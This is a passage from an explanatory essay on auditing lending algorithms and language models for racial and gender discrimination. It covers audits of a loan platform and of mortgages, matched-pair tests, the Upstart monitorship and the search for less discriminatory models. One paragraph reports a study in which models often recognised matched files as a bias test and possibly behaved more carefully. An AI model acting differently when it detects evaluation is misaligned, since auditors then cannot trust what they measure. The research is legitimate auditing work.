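A third possibility is that Black borrowers and men shopped around more and accepted only good offers. To test this, Coots and colleagues predicted the return on each later application the platform approved, assuming everyone took the loan they had first requested. The gaps between groups remained. Black applicants were also more likely than white applicants to accept an offer (16.4% against 13.4%), although one would expect pickier applicants to accept less often.

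This check is weaker than it looks because the model behind the predictions was trained on data from people who had accepted loans. If safer Black applicants had shopped around and borrowed elsewhere, the platform's remaining Black borrowers would have been unusually risky, and the model would have predicted low returns for Black applicants in general.

Three-year loans from 2019 were also still being repaid when the pandemic began, and no lender could have predicted it when setting prices. If the pandemic hit Black borrowers harder, their loans would have earned less even with an accurate pricing model. The substitute model wouldn't rule this out, because Coots and colleagues trained and tested it on the same group of loans. But they cite other studies in which credit scores underestimated risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women, so the pandemic is unlikely to be the whole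 explanation.

The audit also depends on estimates of borrowers' race and gender, and errors in these estimates can make the gaps look smaller or larger than they are. Assigning each borrower to the most likely group gave similar results, but this doesn't rule out such errors, because both methods use the same names and addresses.

The audit's most important limitation is that it tested prices only on loans the platform made. Coots and colleagues point out that a lender could reject minority applicants at random, charge the rest fair prices, and still pass the test. So their finding that Black borrowers got relatively good prices does not show that the platform treated Black applicants fairly when deciding whom to approve.

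### Why blind models misjudge groups

A blind model has to give the same estimate to everyone with the same inputs. If men and women with those inputs default at different rates, the best it can do is average them:

P(Y=1 | X) = Σ P(Y=1 | X, A=a) P(A=a | X),

where the sum runs over the groups. Suppose that 90% of applicants with a certain file belong to group a and default 10% of the time, while the other 10% belong to group b and default 15% of the time. The blind estimate is 10.5% for everyone. This is almost right for group a but far too low for group b. A blind model can therefore look accurate overall and for the majority while it seriously misjudges a minority.

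Coots and colleagues then trained an aware model, which also used the estimated probabilities of race and gender. This corrected the average error for each group, so that predicted default rates matched actual ones, but it barely improved the ranking of borrowers by risk. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the blind model assigns the defaulter the higher risk 66.5% of the time and the aware model 66.7%.

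They simulated what would happen if the platform switched to the aware model.

| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average APR |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | down just over 3 points | up 0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian applicants | up about 1 point | little change |
| Men | down about 0.5 points | up 0.3 points |
| Women | up about 1.5 points | little change |

The changes in approvals are less certain than the errors in pricing, because the model was trained only on people who had received loans and the simulation applies it to people who had not. The aware model also used BISG probabilities, which depend partly on address, so some of the apparent effect of race may have been an effect of neighborhood.

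Federal law forbids using race or gender to underwrite loans, so a lender could not legally make this switch. Coots and colleagues describe a conflict between two ideas of fairness, that lenders should ignore race and gender and that people who are equally likely to repay should get the same terms. On this platform, ignoring gender seems to have cost women money, while ignoring race seems to have helped Black borrowers. Using both in the model could therefore reduce overcharging of women but also make credit scarcer and more expensive for Black applicants.

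Developers could in principle avoid the conflict by finding other information that explains the remaining differences in risk. Coots and colleagues suggest that some borrowers may have relatives or friends who can help them through a bad month, which a credit file doesn't show. It isn't clear how a lender would collect such information. Even if it could, many people would consider it unfair to charge borrowers more because their families have less money, although the pricing would be accurate.

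### Mortgage defaults with recorded race

In *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (2025), Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues at the Philadelphia Fed knew applicants' recorded race but not how lenders made their decisions. They linked confidential federal data on mortgage applications to payment records, which gave them 39.3 million loans made between 2004 and 2021. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within two years.

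Black borrowers defaulted on 8.3% of these loans and white borrowers on 2.3%. Lenders also denied Black applicants more often, so Gaebler and Goel's combined test would be inconclusive.

To find borderline applicants, Elzayn and colleagues looked for people who had submitted nearly identical applications to more than one lender and received both an approval and a denial. The data don't identify individuals, so they used an algorithm to group closely matching applications. They estimated that more than 92% of these groups each came from a single person, partly by checking how often a group contained two completed loans, since nobody can take out two first mortgages on the same home.

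Borderline Black and Hispanic borrowers defaulted more often than borderline white borrowers. By Becker's logic, lenders were slightly less strict with Black and Hispanic borrowers. Elzayn and colleagues mention several possible reasons, including programs to increase minority lending and lenders considering factors other than the risk of default. Lenders may also have used models that underestimated Black applicants' risk.

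They found this last problem in their own models. At every credit score, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers. The same was largely true at each risk level predicted by a machine-learning model that used many financial details but not race. The pattern appeared in mortgages from 2017, whose two-year repayment records ended before the pandemic. These results, which come from better group labels and a different kind of loan, support Coots and colleagues' finding for Black borrowers.

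The borderline comparison can still suffer from infra-marginality. Suppose one lender's cut-off is a 5% risk and another's is 15%. Anyone between the two could get one approval and one denial, so the borderline applicants from one group might cluster near 5% and those from the other near 15%. The sample may also be atypical, because the people in it had kept applying after a denial or had applied to several lenders at once.

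Elzayn and colleagues compared the result with five other definitions of fairness. One of them has two parts.

| What they compared | Result for Black applicants relative to white applicants |
|---|---|
| Denial rates | Higher |
| Default rates among borrowers | Higher |
| Default rates among borderline borrowers | Higher, which suggests a slightly looser standard |
| Multiple applicants who later repaid | 6 points less likely to have had every application approved |
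| Multiple applicants who later defaulted | About equally likely to have had every application approved (around 15%) |
| Denial rates among applicants with similar finances | Higher, but the gap varied more than sixfold with the choice of controls and model |
| Share of approvals compared with share of the lowest-risk applicants | Slightly overrepresented among approvals |

Lenders were less strict with borderline Black borrowers, yet they denied more of the Black applicants who went on to repay. These findings are compatible, because even a lender with perfect risk estimates and a single cut-off can produce the second. Suppose the lender rejects anyone with a default risk above 10%, and half of group b's applicants have an 8% risk and half a 12% risk. Out of 100 applicants in group b, 90 would repay, but the lender turns down the 44 of them who are in the riskier half. If everyone in group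 a has a risk below 10%, the lender turns down no one in that group.

A high denial rate among people who would have repaid therefore shows who is harmed by the lender's uncertainty, but not that the lender applied a double standard. Elzayn and colleagues could measure this rate only among people who eventually got a mortgage from some lender. That excludes applicants whom every lender rejected, for whom an unfair denial would have mattered most.

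## Submitting matched test applications

An auditor who has none of a lender's records can still send it test applications. She writes two that match in every respect but one, submits both and compares the responses. In real loan files, one group may have lower incomes, more debts and different addresses than another, and the auditor has to adjust for all these differences. In an experiment, she decides what each application contains, so she knows nothing else differs.

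If w stands for everything she holds fixed and she changes one input from x₀ to x₁, the effect on a program's decision is

f(x₁, w) − f(x₀, w).

She observes both terms, which is impossible for a single decision about a real person because of Holland's fundamental problem. She also avoids much of the dispute over whether race itself can be a cause, because she changes a name or a field on a form rather than anyone's race.

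### Pairs of e-mails to loan officers

Researchers first used this method on people. In *Discrimination in Mortgage Lending*, Hanson, Hawley and colleagues (2016) e-mailed a nationally representative sample of US mortgage loan officers to ask for help with a home loan. Each officer received two inquiries, which could differ in the client's race (signaled by name), credit score or both. To choose first names, the researchers searched New York City birth records from 1990 for those that parents of only one race tended to give their sons. They dropped most names of Muslim or Jewish origin so that officers wouldn't be reacting to religion. They also varied the greeting and wording at random, because two identical e-mails would have revealed the experiment.

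The share of officers who answered only the white client was 1.8 percentage points higher than the share who answered only the Black client. Subtracting one share from the other accounts for e-mails that officers overlooked by accident. A Black name reduced the chance of a reply by about as much as a credit score 71 points lower. Officers were also less likely to send Black clients a follow-up message.

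Testing in person shows more of how staff treat customers, but two testers never match exactly, and staff may react to some difference other than race. The CFPB's *Matched-Pair Testing in Small Business Lending Markets* (2024) describes 50 such tests, which the agency ran with the Justice Department at 50 bank branches in Virginia and New York. In each, a Black tester and a white tester separately asked about credit for a small business. The Black testers had slightly stronger financial profiles. Staff expressed interest in lending to 40% of the white testers and 23% of the Black testers, according to *CFPB Study Confirms Advocates’ Findings*, a commentary by NCRC, a coalition that campaigns for fair lending. Staff steered 59% of Black testers and 39% of white testers toward products they hadn't asked for, such as credit cards.

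The CFPB cautions that these results don't describe the wider market or any particular bank. Neither experiment measured approvals, since nobody completed an application. But loan files would never have revealed this treatment, because it happened before the application stage.

### The 2020 test of Upstart

With an online lender, the tester fills in a web form instead of writing to a loan officer. Some lenders quote a price after only a soft credit inquiry, which checks the applicant's credit file without affecting their score. For *Educational Redlining* (2020), the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, chose to test Upstart, whose model considered applicants' education, partly because it quoted prices this way.

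The hypothetical applicant was a 24-year-old analyst in New York City with a bachelor's degree, a salary of $50,000 and $5,000 in savings. He had been in his job for five months and wanted $30,000 to refinance his student loans. The group requested quotes with different colleges on the form and highlighted three of the colleges, including Howard, a historically Black university, and New Mexico State, which enrolls many Hispanic students.

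| College | APR | Origination fee | Total repaid over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York University (NYU) | 16.34% | $1,231 | $42,288 |
| New Mexico State University | 19.23% | $1,862 | $44,011 |
| Howard University | 21.29% | $1,960 | $45,785 |

The Howard graduate would repay about $3,500 more than the NYU graduate. He would also have $729 less to put toward his old loans, because the fee comes out of the $30,000. On a three-year loan the difference in total repayments was only $583.

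Upstart's co-founder Paul Gu replied in *Upstart’s Commitment to Fair Lending* that one person had made all 26 requests over two and a half months, and that that person's credit report had changed during that time. Gu also accused the group of picking the three results that best suited its argument. Bloomberg's *Lender Disputes Accusations of Discrimination Based on College* reports Upstart's claim that its underwriting model also changed materially during the test.

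These objections cast real doubt on the $3,500 figure, since part of it may come from a new debt on the tester's file or an update to the model. The group says its other quotes showed the same pattern, but the report gives figures for only three colleges. The test would have been more reliable if the group had requested the NYU and Howard quotes on the same day, in random order, and then repeated the NYU request to check that the price hadn't changed. Publishing all 26 quotes would have answered the charge of cherry-picking.

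### What the test proved about Upstart

Evidence beyond the quotes also supports the test's main finding, that the price depended on the applicant's college. Gu confirmed that the model considered groups of schools with similar economic outcomes and educational characteristics. Upstart later told a group of senators that it formed these groups mainly from the average test scores of incoming students, according to Welbeck and Kaufman (2020) of the Student Borrower Protection Center. In their review, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senators warned that this could lead to discrimination because minority students are concentrated in schools with lower average scores.

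Welbeck and Kaufman found scores for 53 historically Black colleges, and only two were in the top half of the groups. Howard had been the only one in the top half when the test was published. If lower groups paid more, graduates of most other historically Black colleges would have received worse quotes than the Howard applicant did.

Gu also said that Upstart's model approved 46% more graduates of schools such as Howard than a traditional model would, at APRs 18% lower. Both this claim and the test result could be true. Suppose a traditional model would charge a Howard graduate 26%, Upstart's model without the college field 19%, and the full model 21%. Upstart would charge her less than the traditional model, but the college field would still raise her rate by two percentage points.

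What the test could not measure is the size of any racial gap among real applicants. Suppose attending a college in a low-scoring group adds three percentage points to the APR, and 40% of group b's applicants attended one, compared with 30% of group a's. The college field then adds

3 × (0.40 − 0.30) = 0.3 points

to the gap in average APR. A tester can estimate the 3, but the two shares have to come from data on the people who apply. Other inputs could widen the gap, close it or reverse it. The test also couldn't show whether graduates of low-scoring colleges default more often, which Upstart would need to establish to justify using the field. (A later monitorship, whose final report the Student Borrower Protection Center announced jointly with Upstart, examined approval rates and prices.)

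### Language models as underwriters

Experiments are easiest to run on a language model, because a researcher can submit thousands of loan files without involving a lender or a credit bureau. For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in April 2024 on GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the leading models. They made six versions of each of 1,000 real mortgage applications, one for each combination of two races and three credit scores. They asked the model whether to approve each loan and what interest rate to charge.

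In the main experiment, the file contained a line stating the applicant's race. Other versions left out that line and signaled race through the applicant's name or city. The table combines the main result with figures for names and cities from Bowen and colleagues' January 2026 slides.

| Signal that the applicant was Black | Approval rate compared with white applicants | Interest rate compared with white applicants |
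|---|---|---|
| A line stating race | 8.5 points lower | 0.35 points higher |
| Name | 1.3 points lower | 0.10 points higher |
| City with a large Black population | No detectable difference | 0.06 points higher |

The effect of a name is the more realistic of the first two, since a lender has little reason to put race in the file. An instruction to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap in the main experiment and reduced the interest-rate gap to 0.14 points. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), which also stated race in simulated mortgage files, found that the rate gap depended on the model and the prompt.

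Most tests of newer models have found no penalty for Black applicants. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues gave 2,500 synthetic loan applications to seven models, most of them from 2025. Five of the models favored women, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Two favored minority applicants, by up to six points in Claude Sonnet 4. Three were also more likely to approve applicants who seemed proficient in English, which could disadvantage immigrants.

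Arcuschin and colleagues looked for influences that the models didn't mention in their written reasoning. They dropped any factor that a model cited in more than 30% of the relevant responses, so a model that openly counted an applicant's race against her would not appear in these results. A missing entry in their tables therefore doesn't show that a model was neutral.

Two studies that changed only names found no gap in approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, compared 1,500 pairs of mortgage files with typically Black and typically white names, using small models whose weights anyone can download. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. They put 40 names on each of 12 credit files and asked the models to rate, rank, and approve or reject the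 applications. They ran similar tests on job applications and medical cases.

None of their 36 comparisons by race or gender remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, 36 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about two false alarms on average. If anything, the models rated credit files with Black names slightly higher, by 0.045 points on a five-point scale. But twelve files are a small sample to base conclusions about lending on, and the rankings were too imprecise to rule out a small penalty.

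Models can also recognize a test, and may be more careful when they do. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four files that differed only in name, and the models ranked all four equally. When asked an open question about the purpose of the request, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also tied files that differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so the ties don't prove that they were suppressing a preference. They never described the request as a bias test when asked the same question about a single application. An auditor should therefore submit matched files one at a time.

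A name can affect an application without directly changing the approval decision. *MortarBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that process mortgages, added deposits to applicants' bank statements and asked models which ones might come from abroad. Models flagged deposits from companies with non-English names about 65 percentage points more often than those from companies with English names. A lender that used such a model might ask some applicants for more paperwork. Bhutta and colleagues found that mortgage lenders often cite incomplete or unverifiable information when they deny minority applicants.

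### Testing a model and testing a lender

Results for a language model don't carry over directly to any lender. Bowen and colleagues don't expect lenders to use off-the-shelf models for mortgage underwriting, and Tripathy and Buckmann note that language models are not standard tools for predicting credit risk. A lender that does use one might remove names first, or use it only to read bank statements and leave the decision to a conventional risk model. It would also write its own prompt, and adding a short instruction to the prompt eliminated the approval gap in GPT-4 Turbo.

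A gap in a bare model is therefore a warning to lenders that plan to build on it, but the absence of a gap doesn't show that they won't discriminate. To learn how a working lender treats applicants, the auditor has to send applications through the lender's own system, as the Student Borrower Protection Center did.

### When no response means nothing

Suppose an auditor gets permission to run a lender's program and adds a race field to each test application. She submits a million pairs that differ only in that field, and every pair gets the same decision. If the program never reads the field, this result was certain before she began, because the program runs the same calculation on the same inputs for both applications in a pair.

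The lender described earlier, which approved every high earner and nobody else, would pass this test despite its approval gap of 40 percentage points. A test that changes names has the same weakness if the approval rule doesn't use names.

Finding no difference between applications that differ only in the applicant's name is more informative for a language model than for a conventional blind model. A language model has no fixed list of inputs, so a name anywhere in the file might affect its answer, just as it might affect the decision of a loan officer who sees it. For a conventional blind model, the auditor learns more by changing inputs that differ between groups, such as college or address, and then finding out how common each value is among each group's applicants.

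### Limits on testing from outside

A tester can't use a fictitious applicant, because the lender uses the applicant's name, address and Social Security number to find a credit bureau file, and a fictitious person doesn't have one. If a real person applies under a different name, the lender may fail to find her file or reject her at the identity check. In practice, she can change only what she reports herself, such as her college, job or income, and the lender may verify some of that before making the loan. This makes it hard to test how a working lender responds to names, though researchers can easily test this in language models.

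Test applications also carry legal risks. Lenders' terms of use commonly require truthful answers, and knowingly giving a federally insured bank false information to influence a loan decision can be a crime. In reply, Gu described the person who tested Upstart as "misrepresenting his education". A tester who requests a quote but never takes the loan does less harm than a fraudster, but a research group would still want a lawyer's advice before starting.

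Even where names can be tested, they signal more than race. Some typically Black names are also more common among poorer families, and Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of race from that of family income. An auditor can reduce the problem by choosing names held by people with similar average incomes or education, or by using many names and checking whether the result depends on only a few of them.

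The hardest limit is the number of applications an auditor can submit. A rule with 20 yes-or-no inputs can receive more than a million different applications, and the test of Upstart used 26. Results from so few may not hold for other applicants, since college might matter a great deal for a 24-year-old with a short credit history and hardly at all for a 50-year-old with a long one. Lenders may also notice and block someone who keeps applying.

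Approvals are especially uninformative when the auditor has few attempts. The lender described earlier adds five percentage points to every woman's estimated risk of default and denies anyone above 10%. A matched pair gets different decisions only if the estimate before the addition is between 5% and 10%. If the test applicants' estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 40%, only about one pair in eight will reveal the discrimination, and an auditor who submits ten pairs has about a 26% chance of missing it.

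Quoted interest rates reveal more than approvals do. With a target return of 7%, this lender would approve both a man with a 3% risk and a woman with the same finances, but charge him 10.3% interest and her 16.3%. An outside tester should therefore compare quoted rates wherever she can, and test approvals with applicants near the cut-off. She may need several attempts to find the cut-off, whereas a lender testing its own program can look it up and run thousands of pairs on either side of it.

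## Audits with access to the model or to group labels

A lender can test its own model far more thoroughly than an outsider can. It has every input and decision, and it can retrain the model to see whether another version would produce a smaller gap in approval rates between groups. Outside the mortgage market, though, it usually has to estimate applicants' race, as an outsider would.

### How lenders test their own models

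Lenders seldom publish their tests, and regulators keep their examinations confidential. To find out what happens in practice, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside specialists and regulators from dozens of organizations for *The Fair Lending Model*.

Every interviewee who worked at a lender covered by fair-lending law described a compliance team. These teams usually rate each model by how directly it affects customers, and they give the closest scrutiny to models that approve or price loans.

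Reviewers start with the inputs. They remove protected characteristics, ask whether each remaining input has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, and measure how closely it tracks race or another protected characteristic. A former regulator said lenders often keep a red list of banned inputs, a yellow list of inputs that need more analysis, and a green list of inputs with a clear relationship to credit.

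The riskiest models then go through a disparate-impact test. Lenders commonly compute the adverse impact ratio or compare the groups' average scores, but practice varies widely. One lender compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and considered a model low-risk if it didn't widen the historical differences. A model can pass this check despite a large gap in approval rates, and the lender has no reason to look for an alternative. Another lender often skipped statistical tests for models that used ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could justify using those models. Testing mostly covered race and sex, although the law protects other characteristics too.

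Interviewees blamed some of this variation on regulators, who had never set a method or a threshold. Practice converged where regulators had been clearer. For example, BISG became standard after the CFPB published its 2014 paper on the method.

Many lenders keep group data away from the people who build models, so that nobody can put race into one. One engineer said that developers at their firm would be told to change a model but could not see the test it had failed. Another lender gave developers a tool that estimates the gap between groups, but limited how often they could use it, because a developer who ran it 150 times with small changes could infer a lot about applicants' race.

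Black and colleagues found that examinations drove this work much more than lawsuits did. Bank regulators examine lenders routinely, without waiting for a complaint. One lawyer said the company searched for alternatives mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination, and without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review".

The interviews took place before the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B, and the agency has also cut back its examinations. If lenders tested mainly because of examinations, some have probably reduced their testing since. The study left out small lenders and state regulators, and people who work in compliance have some reason to describe that work favorably.

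### Whether an input stands in for race

An input can correlate closely with race and still be a legitimate measure of risk, as income often is. Sandy, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions*, quote the FDIC's description of a proxy as a factor "so highly correlated with a prohibited basis that it serves as a proxy". This description doesn't specify how high the correlation has to be.

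*Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) gives a more useful definition of a close proxy as an input that helps predict default solely or largely because it is correlated with a protected characteristic. The report is the last of four by Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm that examined Upstart's model.

Suppose groups a and b are the same size, and 70% of group a and 30% of group b own a certain brand of phone. Owners default 8% of the time and everyone else 12%. The table shows two ways these default rates could arise.

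| Default rate | Phone stands in for group | Phone predicts default by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Group a, owners | 5% | 8% |
| Group a, others | 5% | 12% |
| Group b, owners | 15% | 8% |
| Group b, others | 15% | 12% |
| All owners | 8% | 8% |
| All others | 12% | 12% |

If the phone is only a proxy for group, it will not predict default within each group. The auditor needs group labels and repayment records to check this. If the labels are estimated, some people labeled a will belong to b. They are less likely to own the phone and more likely to default, so the phone will seem to predict default even among people labeled a. The auditor may then wrongly conclude that the phone is more than a proxy.

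Testing inputs one at a time can also miss proxies that a model creates by combining them. Suppose members of group a always give the same answer to two yes-or-no questions, while members of group b always answer yes to one and no to the other. If half of each group answers yes to each question, neither answer alone helps predict a person's group, but the two together identify it exactly. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) acknowledges that the monitors could not rule out such combinations inside Upstart's model.

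### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A model that doesn't use race, gender or proxies for them can still approve one group at a much higher rate than another. The lender then has to ask whether another model would predict repayment about as well with a smaller gap in approval rates.

Suppose a lender's current model approves 60% of group a and 48% of group b, an adverse impact ratio of 0.80. The lender has decided to search for an alternative whenever the ratio is below 0.90. It measures performance by how often the model ranks a borrower who defaulted as riskier than one who repaid. It trains other versions and tests them all on applicants left out of the training data.

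| Model | Group a approved | Group b approved | Ratio | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 60% | 48% | 0.80 | 70.0% |
| Without employer | 60% | 49% | 0.82 | 69.9% |
| Without ZIP code | 59% | 51% | 0.86 | 68.0% |
| New training settings | 60% | 54% | 0.90 | 69.8% |

The lender next discards any version that creates a new gap for another group, such as women or older applicants, or that predicts one group's risk much less accurately. If the model with new settings passes both checks, the lender still has to decide whether to accept a 0.2-percentage-point drop in performance.

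Most lenders in Black and colleagues' study generated alternative models by removing one input at a time and retraining. This can work when the model is a short table of points, but in a model with thousands of inputs, other inputs usually carry much the same information as the one removed. For example, if a model uses both ZIP code and local house prices, removing either one may barely change the gap between groups. A few lenders instead trained thousands of versions with different designs and chose the fairest one whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the original's.

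Many lenders avoid methods that use race during training because they fear that this would count as disparate treatment. Some lawyers were comfortable using group data, but only to choose among finished models. Even then, the business side makes the final decision and may refuse any loss of performance. An outside specialist described developers who rejected an alternative that scored 0.49 because the original scored 0.50.

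A search that finds nothing may simply have been a poor search. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed a method that can also prove that no alternative exists within a given class of models. If f₀ is the current model, the computer looks for the model f with the smallest gap that satisfies

share of good borrowers denied by f ≤ share denied by f₀
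share of defaulters approved by f ≤ share approved by f₀.

It needs both conditions because a default costs a lender more than a lost customer does, so two models with the same overall accuracy could earn very different profits.

Gillis and colleagues searched among linear models, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a cut-off. In all 18 trials, run on three public datasets, they found a model with a smaller gap between groups, although some trials allowed slightly more errors. In 15 trials, the gap also shrank on data that the search had not used. In one trial, with credit data on 10,459 people, the gap in wrongful denials fell from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points, and wrongful denials and wrongful approvals both became less common. That trial compared people who had little credit history with people who had more, so it isn't evidence about race.

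When the method finds no alternative, it proves only that no linear model with those inputs would do better on that dataset. A real lender would also lack repayment records for the applicants it denied.

### When a lender can stop searching

Training involves chance. For example, the computer may randomly choose which records to train on and which to keep for testing. A lender can therefore run the same procedure twice and get two models with similar accuracy but different approval gaps. It could keep retraining forever in the hope of getting a better model.

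Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, work out when it can reasonably stop. Let c be the cost of training one more model and b the value of reducing the gap by one percentage point. Another model is worth training only if it would reduce the smallest gap found so far by more than c/b points on average. The lender doesn't know this average, but after t models, if the smallest gap is G, it is at most

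G × [1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))],

where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The part in square brackets is an upper limit on the probability that the next model beats the best one so far. Multiplying by G assumes that any better model would eliminate the gap completely, which makes the result very cautious.

With G = 10 points and δ = 5%, the limit is 0.74 points after 100 models and 0.10 points after 1,000. A lender that wouldn't train another model for an expected gain of 0.1 points could stop there and show a court the calculation. (Lenders measure each gap on a limited sample, so the guarantee also needs an assumption about how far the smallest measured gap understates the true one.)

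In Hays and colleagues' experiments on public data, the gains became negligible much sooner. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point. The early gains could be large, since the largest and smallest gaps among the models often differed by about 20 points, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. Each model cost about $0.00004 to train, but on samples of only 3,000 records. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands, which makes training more expensive and probably leaves less variation among models to exploit.

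The guarantee covers only repetitions of one training procedure. A lender that retrained the same design 1,000 times without ever removing ZIP codes could honestly produce the same calculation, so a court should also ask what the lender chose to vary.

### The Upstart monitorship

The dispute over the 2020 test of college names led to the most detailed public audit of an algorithmic lender's model. In December 2020 Upstart, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor. The agreement let the firm choose its own tests after consulting the parties (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). The firm worked with specialists in statistics and machine learning, and Upstart gave them access to its model and data under confidentiality safeguards.

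Upstart changed how it used education before the tests began. It stopped grouping colleges by students' average test scores and grouped them by graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group. If graduates of such a college earn 10% more than the average for these colleges, the model treats them as earning 10% more than the average for all colleges.

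The model predicts each applicant's chances of defaulting and of repaying early. Upstart turns these predictions into an interest rate and approves the applicant if at least one eligible bank accepts loans at that rate. The monitors compared approvals and interest rates across groups, using estimated group labels.

Relman Colfax's monitors found that Black applicants' approval rate was far enough below that of non-Hispanic white applicants to require a search for alternatives. They did not adjust this comparison for creditworthiness, and stressed that the gap alone did not prove a violation. They found no sign that individual inputs were close proxies for race, national origin or sex. Some inputs did reveal whether an applicant was 62 or older, but the monitors found no evidence that these inputs predicted default mainly because they revealed age.

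According to a footnote in the monitor's final report, Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced some disparities in interest rates, but these were below the monitor's threshold for further review. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) therefore overstates the results when it says that the monitor found no pricing disparities.

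By September 2022 the monitors had identified an alternative model that would probably have been viable and would have reduced the disparity for Black applicants. But according to Relman Colfax's summary of the case, Upstart had updated its model before they finished. They therefore recommended that Upstart apply their method to its later models, instead of recommending that alternative.

Upstart accepted most of the method but disagreed with the monitors about how to decide whether an alternative model performs well enough. For example, the current model might score 80.0 for accuracy, with a likely range of 79.0 to 81.0, and a less discriminatory model 79.5. The monitors would accept the alternative because its score falls within the current model's range. Upstart would compare the two models directly on the same applicants. If it found a loss of 0.5 points, give or take 0.2, it would reject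 the alternative as less accurate.

Both calculations can be correct. Two models tend to make mistakes about the same people, so testing both on the same applicants measures the difference between their scores more precisely than it measures either score. Upstart's comparison is the better way to find out whether the alternative is less accurate, but it doesn't show whether a half-point difference matters to the business.

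The monitors' range is also an imperfect answer to that question. If it reflects sampling error, four times as much test data would halve it, even though an inaccurate prediction would cost the lender as much as before. Setting a tolerance in advance, based on the money at stake or the lender's other practices, would make more sense. Relman Colfax gives the example of a lender that rebuilds a model only when its performance falls by more than 5%. Such a lender would have difficulty justifying the rejection of an alternative model over a smaller loss.

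Upstart argued that it has less room for error than a bank because the lenders and investors who fund its loans are very sensitive to accuracy. The alternative model predicted default essentially as well as the current one, but Upstart also needs to predict early repayment. The monitors expected the alternative to benefit Upstart directly but thought it might harm the company indirectly through its lenders and investors.

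Relman Colfax conceded that a court might side with Upstart, but warned that a lender that requires an alternative model to perform as well as the current one would rarely if ever adopt an alternative. The developers trained the current model to do well on the same measure the lender uses for the comparison, so almost any alternative will score slightly worse.

Upstart agreed to search whenever the adverse impact ratio is below 0.90. It also described a newer search technique, in which a second model detects disparities while the first one trains. It planned to use this technique mainly when the ratio is below 0.80, citing its cost. The monitors had not verified how well the technique works.

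### Massachusetts's settlement with Earnest

Upstart had agreed to its audit, but the student lender Earnest Operations faced an investigation by Massachusetts, which announced a settlement on July 10, 2025. The headline of the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) refers to "unlawful practices", but no court ruled on the case, and Earnest denied breaking any law.

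Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate among former students of the applicant's college. In the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document filed in court, the Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants. The state also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact and that, until June 2023, it automatically rejected applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card.

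The state also alleged that until 2018 Earnest's employees could override the model without a written policy on when to do so, and that similar applicants sometimes got different results. It alleged that Earnest then designed another model partly to copy these decisions. A model trained this way can reproduce employees' biases even if it never receives a group label.

The settlement document gives no approval rates and no estimate of the gap, so auditors can't tell from it how much any of these practices affected applicants. It is useful to them mainly for what Earnest agreed to do. Besides paying $2.5 million, the company must stop using college default rates and college rankings in its models, test its models every year, and keep each applicant's inputs, prediction, decision, price and repayment history. The state can demand the raw data on Massachusetts applicants.

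These records would supply X, D and Y. The settlement doesn't require Earnest to ask applicants their race, so the company will presumably have to estimate it. The settlement also doesn't set a threshold for an unacceptable gap or specify how much performance Earnest must give up to reduce one, which Upstart and its monitor disagreed about.

### Running every lender's rule on the same people

Comparing lenders is also hard for a regulator because the approval gap depends on who applies as well as on the rule. Suppose two lenders both approve everyone who earns at least $4,000 a month. At one, 60% of applicants from group a and 55% from group b earn that much, so the gap is five points. At the other, the shares are 70% and 40%, so the same rule produces a 30-point gap.

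The regulator could instead run both rules on a common test population of people whose inputs and group labels it already holds. If 65% of group a and 45% of group b in that population earn at least $4,000, both lenders get a gap of 20 percentage points. Any difference between the lenders' results must come from their rules. Neither lender needs to know anyone's race, and the regulator can run the test before a lender starts using a new model.

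This approach is called "discrimination stress testing", after the Federal Reserve's tests of how banks would fare in an imagined recession. As in those tests, the regulator would keep some details secret, because a lender that knew exactly who was in the file could adjust its model to produce a small gap only for those people.

The main difficulty is building the file. It would need every input to every lender's model, including information that only one lender collects, such as how an applicant filled in its form. Bakker and colleagues linked credit and census records, which shows that a government could build part of such a file. The government would also have to choose whether the file should represent the whole country or the areas that a lender serves. To measure the gap among a lender's own applicants, which may differ from the gap in the test population, the auditor needs those applicants'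 group labels.

### Group labels that the lender never sees

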